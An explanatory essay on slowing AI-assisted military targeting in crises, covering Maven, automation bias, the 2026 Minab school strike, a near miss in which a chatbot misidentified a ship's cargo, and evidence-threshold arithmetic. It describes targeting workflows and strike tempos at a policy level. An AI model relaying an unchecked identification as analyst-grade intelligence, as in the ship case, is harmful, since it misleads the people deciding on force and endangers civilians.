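# Slowing AI-assisted military decisions in a crisis: evidence thresholds, visible uncertainty and mandatory pauses

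## What is crisis-mode design, and which systems is it for?

Crisis-mode design is the proposal that, in a crisis, military software that recommends targets or plans should require stronger evidence than usual, show the gaps in its information, and hold a decision until a person has checked it. "Crisis mode" is a convenient label for a family of such proposals, not an established doctrine.

Suppose a duty officer receives a recommendation at 02:40 to strike a warehouse near a port. The ordinary screen shows a satellite image with the building outlined, the words "missile storage", a confidence figure of 91%, a suggested weapon and an "Approve" button. Crisis mode uses the same algorithm but changes the conditions for acting on its recommendation. The screen shows the same building and the same 91%, along with the 95% that the recommendation has to reach. It also lists the evidence, which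 is one drone pass from the previous afternoon and a database entry on the building's function that nobody has revised for six years, and gives an alternative interpretation, that the building is a food depot. The "Approve" button stays disabled until the officer has typed in her own judgment and a second analyst has confirmed the building's present use.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

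The software behind both screens is an AI decision-support system. It gathers and interprets data and recommends targets or plans, while a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software to the 1970s, when it ran on hand-built decision trees. Newer systems learn patterns from large volumes of data. The paper places the software's work in the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of combat decisions by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. The software first turns raw intelligence into a coherent picture, then generates and ranks possible courses of action.

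Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, define these systems by six functions. A system combines many kinds of data in one knowledge base, generates insights for each user's role, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its knowledge base with other authorised users, and connects directly to existing military systems. The automation matters here because, if software both prepares the recommendation and transmits the resulting order, the human decision may be the only slow step between them.

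An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets after activation without further action by an operator. Crisis mode can do little during such an attack because no operator is making decisions that it could slow. US policy also reflects this distinction. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets to a human commander.

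### From sensor data to strike

No single program takes in raw data and puts out an approved target. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by analysts at a London defence institute, describes the Maven Smart System, the main US decision-support platform, as a host for many separate tools, each of which performs or assists one task. Somewhat simplified, the path and AI's present entry points look like this:

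1. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted communications supply raw data. AI enters immediately, as vision models find and classify objects in images and language software sorts text.
2. Analysts turn findings into database entries, with a location and a function. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), the US instruction on target development, covers the Modernized Integrated Database, which holds records on foreign forces and installations. AI tools fuse stored records with live feeds, so a stale entry can sit beside a fresh one, a danger that the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, made concrete.
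3. Staff nominate an object as a target and others vet it. Language models can now produce candidate lists by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.
4. Planners rank the nominations and match each to a weapon and a unit. Software ranks by strategic importance, proposes the best-placed unit and estimates collateral damage.
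5. Reviewers check the case. US doctrine calls for positive identification, an estimate of collateral damage weighed against military necessity, and legal review, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, summarise it. AI has reached this step too: The Guardian reported, in an account relayed by The Decoder, that Maven uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.
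6. A commander approves or refuses. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, insisted in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".
7. Forces carry out the strike. In the Army's version, Maven sends target data and fire orders to artillery units once a person has approved them. Afterwards the system can review damage reports and generate a new target list within minutes.

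The 2016 instruction also defines a time frame for "expedited" vetting, so the rules already provide a faster process for urgent cases. Crisis mode would add a slower process for grave ones.

The commander exercises formal authority at the sixth step, and by then software may have shaped everything the commander sees. RUSI's analysts acknowledge that it remains unclear how closely people oversaw the AI-enabled steps in Iran.

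### The Maven Smart System

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort drone footage with computer vision. It is now a platform that combines radar signals, imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that it replaces eight or nine separate systems. The government owns the platform and Palantir develops it. Officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson counts more than 179 data feeds (GZERO Media, 2026, *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets*). A senior Pentagon official said that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

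Maven began using large language models, which read and write ordinary text, in late 2024 with Anthropic's Claude. Manson reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day without them and 5,000 with them. The higher figure is about one target every 17 seconds. The government has since barred Anthropic from military work after a dispute over limits on Claude's use. Kane and Chaudhry count eight AI vendors now authorised for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks, up from one.

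The best-known figure about Maven is the count of about 1,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They struck 13,000 in 38 days. It is much less certain how many of those targets a machine first suggested. The Washington Post, whose report was the basis for The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), linked the first day's pace to Maven and Claude. According to The Decoder, however, the Post reported that the system suggested "hundreds" of targets. Kane and Chaudhry credit it with generating and prioritising roughly 1,000. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) traced the account of Claude's role to two unnamed sources and noted that the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it used the model. The 1,000 figure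 is safest read as the number of targets struck with Maven's help, not the number it suggested.

Comparisons with earlier wars need similar care. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day of the Iran campaign a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. In Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Cooper described the campaign as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which did not use Maven. Both statements can be true only if they measure different things, and neither separates the software's effect from that of the aircraft, missiles and years of planning.

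The claim that 20 people now do the work of 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps adopted Maven. It compares the corps with the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 Iraq war, which had a staff of more than 2,000. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a US advocacy group, the corps matched that cell's efficiency in exercises, whereas the 2003 cell worked in a real war. The comparison also doesn't show how often the output is right. In the corps's own evaluations, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Kane and Chaudhry know of no more recent public test, so it is unclear whether the gap has closed since.

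The ambition is for more speed. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes Probasco's report on the ultimate goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One commander taking them in turn would have 3.6 seconds for each.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The time available for a check depends on the kind of target. Deliberate targeting covers targets that forces plan to strike in advance, such as a command bunker that has stood for 20 years. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear during operations and may soon be gone, which *Joint Publication 3-60*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, calls "targets of opportunity". This usually includes a missile launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel.

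Deliberate air strikes have traditionally taken days to plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the standard US cycle, which takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the flying day. Staffs spend 12 hours on objectives, 24 on developing and nominating targets, 30 on matching them to weapons and aircraft, and 6 on writing the orders, with some overlap. The target list locks 36 hours before execution. Only a few aircraft stand by for dynamic targets, so a commander who suddenly wants to strike dozens of existing targets sooner may have to wait three or four days. One of the two authors saw these delays repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks in Iraq in 2003.

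The planning took 72 hours because it was complex, and nobody designed the delay as a safeguard. But it gave people days in which they might notice a mistake, and software that shortens the cycle removes that time along with the drudgery. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that staffs working on ammunition resupply can use the time they save either to respond faster or to review plans and explore alternatives. Staffs choosing targets have the same choice. Crisis mode amounts to a rule, set in advance, that some of the saved time goes to review in grave cases.

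### Automation bias and missing options

Such a rule is needed because people under pressure do not reliably check what software gives them. The tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it is called automation bias. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little information about why the machine had flagged each target. The problem predates machine learning. In 2003 crews of the Patriot air-defence system trusted its automated threat classifications over contrary human observations, and Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

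The Patriot crews at least had the contrary evidence available. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a different failure, in which the system filters out competing explanations and then presents a single "best" target, so the commander approves the only option on the screen. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, rightly distinguishes this from automation bias, because the remedies differ. Training officers to be sceptical helps them question what they can see, but it does much less to help them consider alternatives the system never showed them.

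### Three features, three failures

An evidence threshold is how probable a claim must be before anyone acts on it. Raising the threshold guards against acting on claims that are too likely to be false. Suppose it is normally 80% and rises to 95% in a crisis. About 200 of every 1,000 recommendations that just meet the normal threshold would be wrong, compared with about 50 of every 1,000 that just meet the crisis threshold. These figures hold only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims given 80% are true 80% of the time. Current systems are not guaranteed to be well calibrated. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence, and those answers will pass even a strict threshold.

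Making uncertainty visible shows users the gaps in knowledge that a clean display hides. Many of these gaps concern provenance, meaning where a piece of information came from, how old it is and what was done to it. In the warehouse example, the 91% figure hides the fact that the entry is six years old. The display should also show rival explanations, which answers Talbert's worry about options that disappear upstream. The CSET report on AI for operational commanders, from the Georgetown research centre where Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco work, treats questions such as what an enemy will do next as irreducibly uncertain, so more data will not settle them. A display that gave a precise percentage for such questions would mislead.

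A mandatory pause is meant to prevent people from approving a recommendation without examining it. It sets a minimum time that must pass, or a check that must be completed, before anyone can approve. Proposals go as low as five seconds, the figure suggested by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group. An officer can still wait out the pause without thinking about the recommendation, so some designs use cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes a person think before seeing or accepting advice, for example by recording their own judgment first. Any fixed rule will sometimes be wrong for the situation, so most versions also need a waiver, which is a recorded decision by an authorised person to skip a required pause or check.

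No single feature is enough on its own. With only a threshold, the warehouse might pass at 97% because of the old database entry. With only a pause, the officer would have time to think but no new information to consider. A full account of the uncertainty doesn't help if she approves before reading it.

### Where it would apply, and whether it exists

Crisis mode is best suited to deliberate targeting and strategic strikes, where hours or days are available and errors are hard to undo. Talbert would relax crisis mode's friction in missile defence and against drone swarms, where survival depends on seconds. Dynamic targeting lies in between. Warning systems are also candidates. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, points out that AI can flag unusual military activity in seconds, but judging the rival's intent still takes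 time. Meanwhile, a precaution such as a visible deployment may look to the other side like preparation for an attack.

No armed force is publicly known to field a complete crisis mode, though classified systems may contain parts of one. The public material is mostly argument. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the US National Defense University, has published a case for building constraints into interface design, escalation thresholds and command workflows. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published a proposal for "circuit breakers" that would restrict military AI when a conflict intensifies past a set level. The closest thing to operational guidance is CSET's recommendation that commanders decide in advance when and where their forces may use decision-support software, and prepare those forces to adapt its settings "as conditions and risk tolerance change". However,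 a commander whose risk tolerance rises in a crisis could use the same settings to loosen the checks.

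## How did two AI-assisted operations in 2026 go wrong?

No armed force is known to field a complete crisis mode, so the nearest thing to a trial is to ask where one would have made a difference in two operations that went wrong in 2026. On 28 February, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which a military database still listed as a naval facility. That spring, US aircraft were already in the air for an operation against a Chinese ship when a closer look showed that the AI-assisted report behind it was wrong.

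Two Bloomberg investigations supply most of the detail on Minab. The Los Angeles Times carried the June one as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) and the September one as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The September article draws on anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, whose report remains unpublished, so readers can't yet check much of their account.

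### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School occupied a two-storey building on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds while the school was in session. The provincial governor put the time at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the United States and Israel began bombing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

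The evidence that the missiles were American is about as strong as it can be without an admission. President Trump told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran" and offered no evidence. The next day Bellingcat, an open-source investigations group, said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, ProPublica reported. NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). In September UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike amounted to a war crime. The US government has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

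Counts of the dead differ. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer gave at least 175, and Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gave at least 168. In early April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reproduces that breakdown. Drop Site News, which interviewed parents, teachers and first responders, also reported 156 dead, including 120 children, though it may not have counted independently of the prosecutor. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead in June and more than 150, including at least 123 children, in September. The later counts of children vary less, from 120 to 123. The total is less certain, but the prosecutor's figure has the advantage of being itemised.

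### How the school stayed on a target list

Anyone can check the change to the site. Military Times reports that Amnesty International analysed satellite images and dated the wall between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. According to Bloomberg's sources and images, the walls and separate entrances were finished no later than 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that the school had its own website and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

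The military didn't update its record of the building when the building changed. According to Bloomberg's June article in the Los Angeles Times, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and noted them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official database that the US uses to develop targets, and the information never reached commanders. The New York Times gives a slightly different account, in which the analyst saw that the building looked like a school and told one other person. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the entry. All of this comes from people familiar with the investigation, not from a published finding.

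It is easy to believe, though, because the weakness was old and well known. Under US doctrine, the Modernized Integrated Database is still the authoritative source for target lists and for lists of places forces must not strike, although it dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual input. At least two of the systems analysts use to record remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described "long-standing deficiencies" in the database in 2020, and its replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some of the records on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year.

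The New York Times reported that targeting officials worked from seven-year-old satellite pictures, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that these pictures did not show the school. But a picture from early 2019 ought to show the wall, and probably the soccer pitch that was visible the year before. Either the pictures were more than seven years old, or they did show a school and the people using them failed to recognise it. In crisis mode, a warning about old pictures would address only the first possibility.

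In late February 2026 Centcom, the US command responsible for the Middle East, was looking for strikes to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other candidates, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. This account comes from Bloomberg's September article in the Los Angeles Times, which does not make clear how much the software's ranking and the planners' own priorities each contributed.

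People should then have reviewed the target one last time. Former officials told Albergotti that this normally happens 24 to 48 hours before a strike, to confirm that planned targets are legitimate. If something seems odd, reviewers can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images of the site pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Joint doctrine also provides for a separate, "optional" process called target vetting, in which officials look at new imagery and at any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable", and Bloomberg reports that Centcom did vet targets before the campaign. So there was probably some review, and the important unknown is what information the reviewers had when they considered this building.

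### Was AI to blame?

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti's sources dismissed AI as the cause and blamed the thousands of people who study satellite photographs and compile target lists in advance. The compound was a fixed site on a list that the US had built over decades, whereas AI at that point mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. On this view, more software would have prevented the strike, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, reached a similar conclusion in Military Times. He had no inside knowledge but thought the missile had almost certainly just gone to the coordinates it received.

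There are good reasons to accept this account. Maven is known to be weak at recognising objects, with accuracy below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data cited by Military Times. That weakness isn't relevant here, because nobody needed the software to recognise a building at fixed coordinates. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no one has published evidence that software chose the school on its own. It also isn't known whether Claude, the language model then in Maven, played any part. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know.

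The officials who spoke to Bloomberg for its September article instead emphasised the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault, which they said compressed the time for finalising targets. Staffs in earlier conflicts spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. Some Centcom personnel also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but said that users of such tools often form their own ideas of what the tools do.

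If the officials are right, this was a less familiar kind of automation bias. The Patriot crews of 2003 believed a machine's classification, whereas some Centcom staff seem to have taken the lack of a warning to mean that someone or something had checked the entry. Scepticism about the software's recommendations would not have protected them, because they were wrong about what the software had already done.

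Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, disputes the finding of over-reliance and thinks human error is likely. In the same CBS interview, which Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports, he said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If those 50 people worked 40-hour weeks, staff time per target has fallen from four hours to about 14 seconds. Sankar meant the comparison as praise, and he has a product to sell. But if his figures are accurate, little checking can happen during planning, so much depends on the reviews before and after it.

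The two accounts are compatible. Badly kept records explain how the school got onto the list, while haste and misplaced reliance may explain why nobody took it off. The evidence for bad records is much stronger, since outsiders can see the school in old satellite images. The case that haste contributed depends on officials' descriptions of a report that no outsider has read. It is also weakened by the fact that people working at an ordinary pace had missed the same error for about seven years. Working more slowly in February would have created a chance to catch the error, but people might still have missed it.

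The Pentagon's report might settle some of this. Investigators submitted their work in April, and Centcom was still reviewing it in June. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By mid-October officials intended to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. There has been no public sign of its release since. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is ongoing, so the 30 days might not start for some time.

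### Would crisis mode have saved the school?

A higher evidence threshold, set as a plain percentage, would probably have made no difference. The entry was official and had passed several reviews, so anyone estimating the probability that it was right would have given a high figure. The threshold could have worked only if confidence in an entry fell as the entry aged. To use invented figures, suppose an entry is 98% likely to be right on the day an analyst writes it, and one military site in a hundred changes its use each year. After seven years without a new check, the probability is 0.98 × 0.99⁷, or about 91%, which is above an ordinary threshold of 80% but below a crisis threshold of 95%. Such a rule would also delay strikes on many genuine targets with old records, but it would at least have led planners to look for new evidence about the building in Minab.

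Showing the gaps in the evidence would have been more useful, especially when staff vetted the site and again at the final review. A reviewer who saw "last confirmed as military" with a date from many years earlier would have had a reason to pause. The 2019 remarks would have been more useful still because they described the actual error, but Maven could not have displayed them while they sat in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. If reviewers did have images showing a soccer pitch, they needed both the date and a prompt to consider what else the building might be.

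A compulsory check could have done more than a timed pause. The building had been a school for years, and another hour spent looking at the same database entry would have revealed nothing new. A rule could have required someone, at the last review before the strike, to confirm the building's present use from a source other than the database. At ten minutes each, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours of work, which twenty analysts could do in a little over eight hours, well within the usual 24 to 48. Ten minutes may be optimistic, and not every building has a website, but this one did. Even an inconclusive result would have mattered, because the law of war presumes that a school is civilian when its use is in doubt.

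The UN investigators reached a related legal conclusion, that the US had not taken every feasible step to confirm it was aiming at a military site, according to the September article in the Los Angeles Times. One feasible step was a review by civilian-harm staff, who had normally reviewed sites like this one in recent years. None of them looked at Minab, after cuts that reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one. Bloomberg notes that it is unclear whether such a review would have led staff to raise the alarm.

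The planners had a serious reason for speed. A day's delay could have lost them the advantage of surprise and given Iranian forces time to disperse or strike first. Postponing the strike on one doubtful building, out of more than 1,000 targets, would have risked much less, and the building would still have been there the next day. A sensible crisis mode for deliberate targets would therefore pause strikes on doubtful targets and let the rest of the operation go ahead.

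### What changed in Maven, and what did not

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. Bloomberg described the changes on 22 September, and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarises them. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source intelligence to give analysts a clearer view of nearby civilian activity, and tightened the procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

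These changes target the right failure and are close to the check that would have found the school's website. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new tools had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but judging how well the tools work would also require knowing how many errors they missed and how many false alarms they raised. Palantir also has a commercial interest in the subject, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection. The Yeshiva World's summary mentions no minimum waiting time or rule that demands more evidence as the stakes rise.

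Maven's most important limit is that it cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a building as a probable school, an analyst still has to take the flag seriously, and someone still has to amend the official record. Until then, planners and other software that use the record will keep getting the old label. The same thing happened in 2019, when the analyst's correct observation was in one system but the official entry in another remained unchanged. Faster detection will produce more corrections, and they will pile up unless someone has the duty and authority to enter them.

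The new checks could also strengthen the habit that the investigators complained about. Staff now have good reason to expect a warning from Maven, which they didn't have before the strike, so they may look less carefully when no warning appears. Suppose the software catches 80% of stale entries and human reviewers, working independently, catch half of what it misses. Together they let 10% through. If the reviewers stop looking, 20% get through. The software would still be an improvement, since human review alone would miss 50% at the same rate, but the risk is a reason to tell users plainly which checks the software has run on each target and which it has not. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another such strike.

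### The Chinese ship

The other case occurred in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military immediately began to plan a response. According to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN exclusive of 18 September, a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. AI was then used again to put the claim into the standard report format. Aircraft were already in the air by the time a closer look stopped the operation.

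CNN's sources are unnamed, and outsiders have little evidence to check their account against. The attack on Minab left a ruined building, with video and satellite images that independent groups could examine. An operation that stops in time leaves hardly any public evidence, so nobody outside the military can tell how common such near misses are. The story is best taken as a credible description of how this kind of error can spread, though its details may need revision.

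The second use of AI, to reformat the claim, added no evidence about the cargo but could easily make the claim more persuasive. Many officers would want to check a raw chatbot answer before sending anyone out, but the same answer in the usual format looks like the work of trained analysts.

It can also make one source look like two. Suppose officers begin with a 10% suspicion that a ship is carrying weapons parts, and that a source is nine times as likely to report them when they are aboard as when they aren't. One report raises the probability to 50%, and a second, independent report raises it to 90%. If the second report only repeats the first in a new format, the probability should stay at 50%, but officers can't know that unless the report records where its claim came from. These numbers are hypothetical, and CNN's account doesn't depend on anyone having made this mistake.

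The easiest safeguard here would have been to record the claim's provenance when drafting the report. The finished document would have needed a note beside the claim, saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo and what material it had used. Later readers could then have questioned the identification before planning began. A note in a separate file would have been of little use, for the same reason that the analyst's remarks on Minab were of little use in a separate tool.

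An evidence threshold would have mattered most at the decision to launch. A good threshold would require at least one piece of evidence that did not pass through the chatbot, such as a cargo document or a separate intelligence source. A confidence figure from the chatbot would not have been enough. Military Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. That was a different kind of AI, but it is a fair warning against relying on a system's own confidence figure.

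The closer look that ended the operation was in effect the check that a mandatory pause would have required, but it came late. It worked, unlike the repeated reviews of the Minab building. One difference is that the analyst who saw the problem in 2019 had no way to change the target record, whereas the look at the ship's cargo led somebody to stop the aircraft. Checking before take-off would have been safer, because military aircraft approaching a Chinese ship can start a confrontation even if they never attack. Aircraft could probably still have reached the ship after a pause, unless it was about to enter port or hand over its cargo. A cargo ship making 15 knots covers only 90 nautical miles in six hours.

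## How strong should the evidence be before anyone acts?

The planners who put the Minab school on the strike list and the officers who sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship both relied on false claims. Requiring certainty would have stopped both operations, but also nearly every other one, because intelligence about an enemy is almost never certain. Somebody has to decide how probable a claim must be before anyone acts on it, and that depends on how bad it would be to act on a false claim or fail to act on a true one.

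### Deriving the threshold

Call the loss from striking the wrong object H, and the loss from letting a real target go B. Suppose an officer thinks that an object is a real target with probability p. If she strikes, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected loss is (1 − p)H. If she holds back, her expected loss is pB. Striking is the better choice only when

(1 − p)H < pB, which rearranges to **p > H/(H + B)**.

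If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 90%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

Rearranging the formula shows that a threshold of t implies H/B = t/(1 − t). Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% in a crisis therefore means treating a wrong strike as 19 times as bad as a missed target, instead of four times as bad. A commander who thinks 19 is far too high or too low has a reason to change the threshold.

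The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. If both losses double, it becomes 2H/(2H + 2B), which is still H/(H + B), so higher stakes alone are no reason to demand stronger evidence. In the case of the Chinese ship, a mistaken attack could start a war with China, which raises H. But if the cargo really were part of a nuclear weapons programme, letting it through would be far worse than missing an ordinary arms shipment, so B rises too. If the usual threshold is 80% and both losses rise fivefold, it stays at 80%. If only H rises fivefold, it goes to just over 95%. A crisis therefore justifies a higher threshold only if it increases the loss from wrongful action proportionally more than the loss from wrongful inaction. That is plausible when the target is a fixed building, but often false when it is a missile launcher about to fire.

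Officers can often look again before choosing, which changes the calculation, but they still face this comparison once time runs out. The comparison covers only mistakes about what the object is. Harm to civilians near a genuine target falls under a separate legal rule, proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

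Two military lawyers, Schmitt and Schauss (2019), reached nearly the same rule from the law of war. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, they proposed that an attack becomes lawful when the value of its desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm multiplied by its probability. The probability of achieving the desired effect depends on three factors: the chance that the target is what the attacker thinks it is, the chance that the weapon destroys it, and the strength of the link between its destruction and the desired effect. If the weapon works equally well whether or not the target has been correctly identified, and the link is certain, the rule reduces to p > H/(H + B), where p is the chance that the identification is correct, H is the value of the unintended harm, and B is the value of the desired effect.

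The evidence threshold should still depend on how likely the strike is to achieve its purpose. Suppose H = 9B and the target is an insurgent commander whose death has only a 50% chance of disrupting his force, because a deputy may take over. The threshold is then 9/(9 + 0.5), or about 95%, instead of the 90% that would apply if disruption were certain. Planners who overrate what a strike will achieve will therefore accept weaker evidence than they should.

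Suppose a truck is carrying either a missile that would kill 40 people or ten civilians. If every death counts equally, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%, so the formula can require officers to destroy a truck that is probably full of civilians. Schmitt and Schauss accept the general direction of this reasoning, since they allow more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. The law professor Adil Haque, whose work they discuss, holds that mistakenly killing an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing someone who may go on to kill. But even if each civilian in the truck is counted three times in H to reflect this, the threshold rises only to 30/70, or 43%, which is still below even odds.

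Haque therefore also sets a floor. However much is at stake, the evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he isn't, and it must be reliable enough to support a belief. Above the floor, Haque requires stronger evidence as the danger falls. A soldier may attack three armed men on a reasonable belief that they are about to attack a much larger number of people. If the men threaten nobody at that moment, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents, which is Haque's highest level. Crisis mode needs a similar floor because people in a crisis can easily imagine a very large B.

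### What one flag is worth

An officer who knows the threshold still needs to know p, which is not the same as the detector's accuracy. Suppose a system scans 10,000 objects, of which 500 are real targets, and it catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects. It will flag 450 targets and 475 other objects, so only 49% of its flags will be correct. This can happen with a detector that isn't especially bad, because ordinary objects outnumber targets by 19 to one, and a 5% error rate among them produces more flags than a 90% success rate among the targets.

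Now suppose the 925 flagged objects go through a second, independent check with the same error rates. It passes 405 of the real targets and about 24 of the other objects, so 94% of the objects still flagged are real targets. But the two checks together miss 95 real targets, up from 50 with the first check alone. A third independent check would remove nearly all the remaining false alarms and miss about 40 more real targets.

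| Rule for striking | Real targets struck | Wrong objects struck | Share correct | Real targets missed | Total loss if H = 9B | Total loss if H = B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 500 | 500B | 500B |
| One check | 450 | 475 | 49% | 50 | 4,325B | 525B |
| Two independent checks | 405 | 24 | 94% | 95 | 309B | 119B |
| Three independent checks | 364 | 1 | 99.7% | 136 | 146B | 137B |

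With H = 9B, striking everything that passes one check is more than eight times as bad as striking nothing, and each further check improves the outcome greatly. With H = B, the third check makes the outcome slightly worse, even without counting the time it takes to collect the evidence, because the real targets it loses matter more than the few errors it removes.

All of this depends on the checks being independent. If the second check uses the same source as the first, it will pass the same 925 objects, and still only 49% of them will be real targets. Many checks in practice are only partly independent. Suppose two analysts look at the same blurred photograph, and half of the objects that fooled the first also fool the second. That leaves 405 real targets and about 237 wrong ones, or 63% correct, although the file shows two confirmations. The repeated reviews of the Minab building had this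 weakness to the extent that they relied on the same old entry.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets the law of war, takes a compatible legal view in its published observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned on military decision-support software. It thinks a commander who relies solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess the available information, and it recommends designs that let users check an output against another source. The arithmetic also shows that the other source must be able to fail independently of the system.

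How often a flag is correct also depends on how common real targets are, even if the detector stays the same. On a test range where half the objects are real targets, this detector's flags would be correct about 95% of the time. Late in a campaign, when forces have already struck the obvious targets, perhaps only 100 of 10,000 objects are real targets. The detector would then produce 90 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

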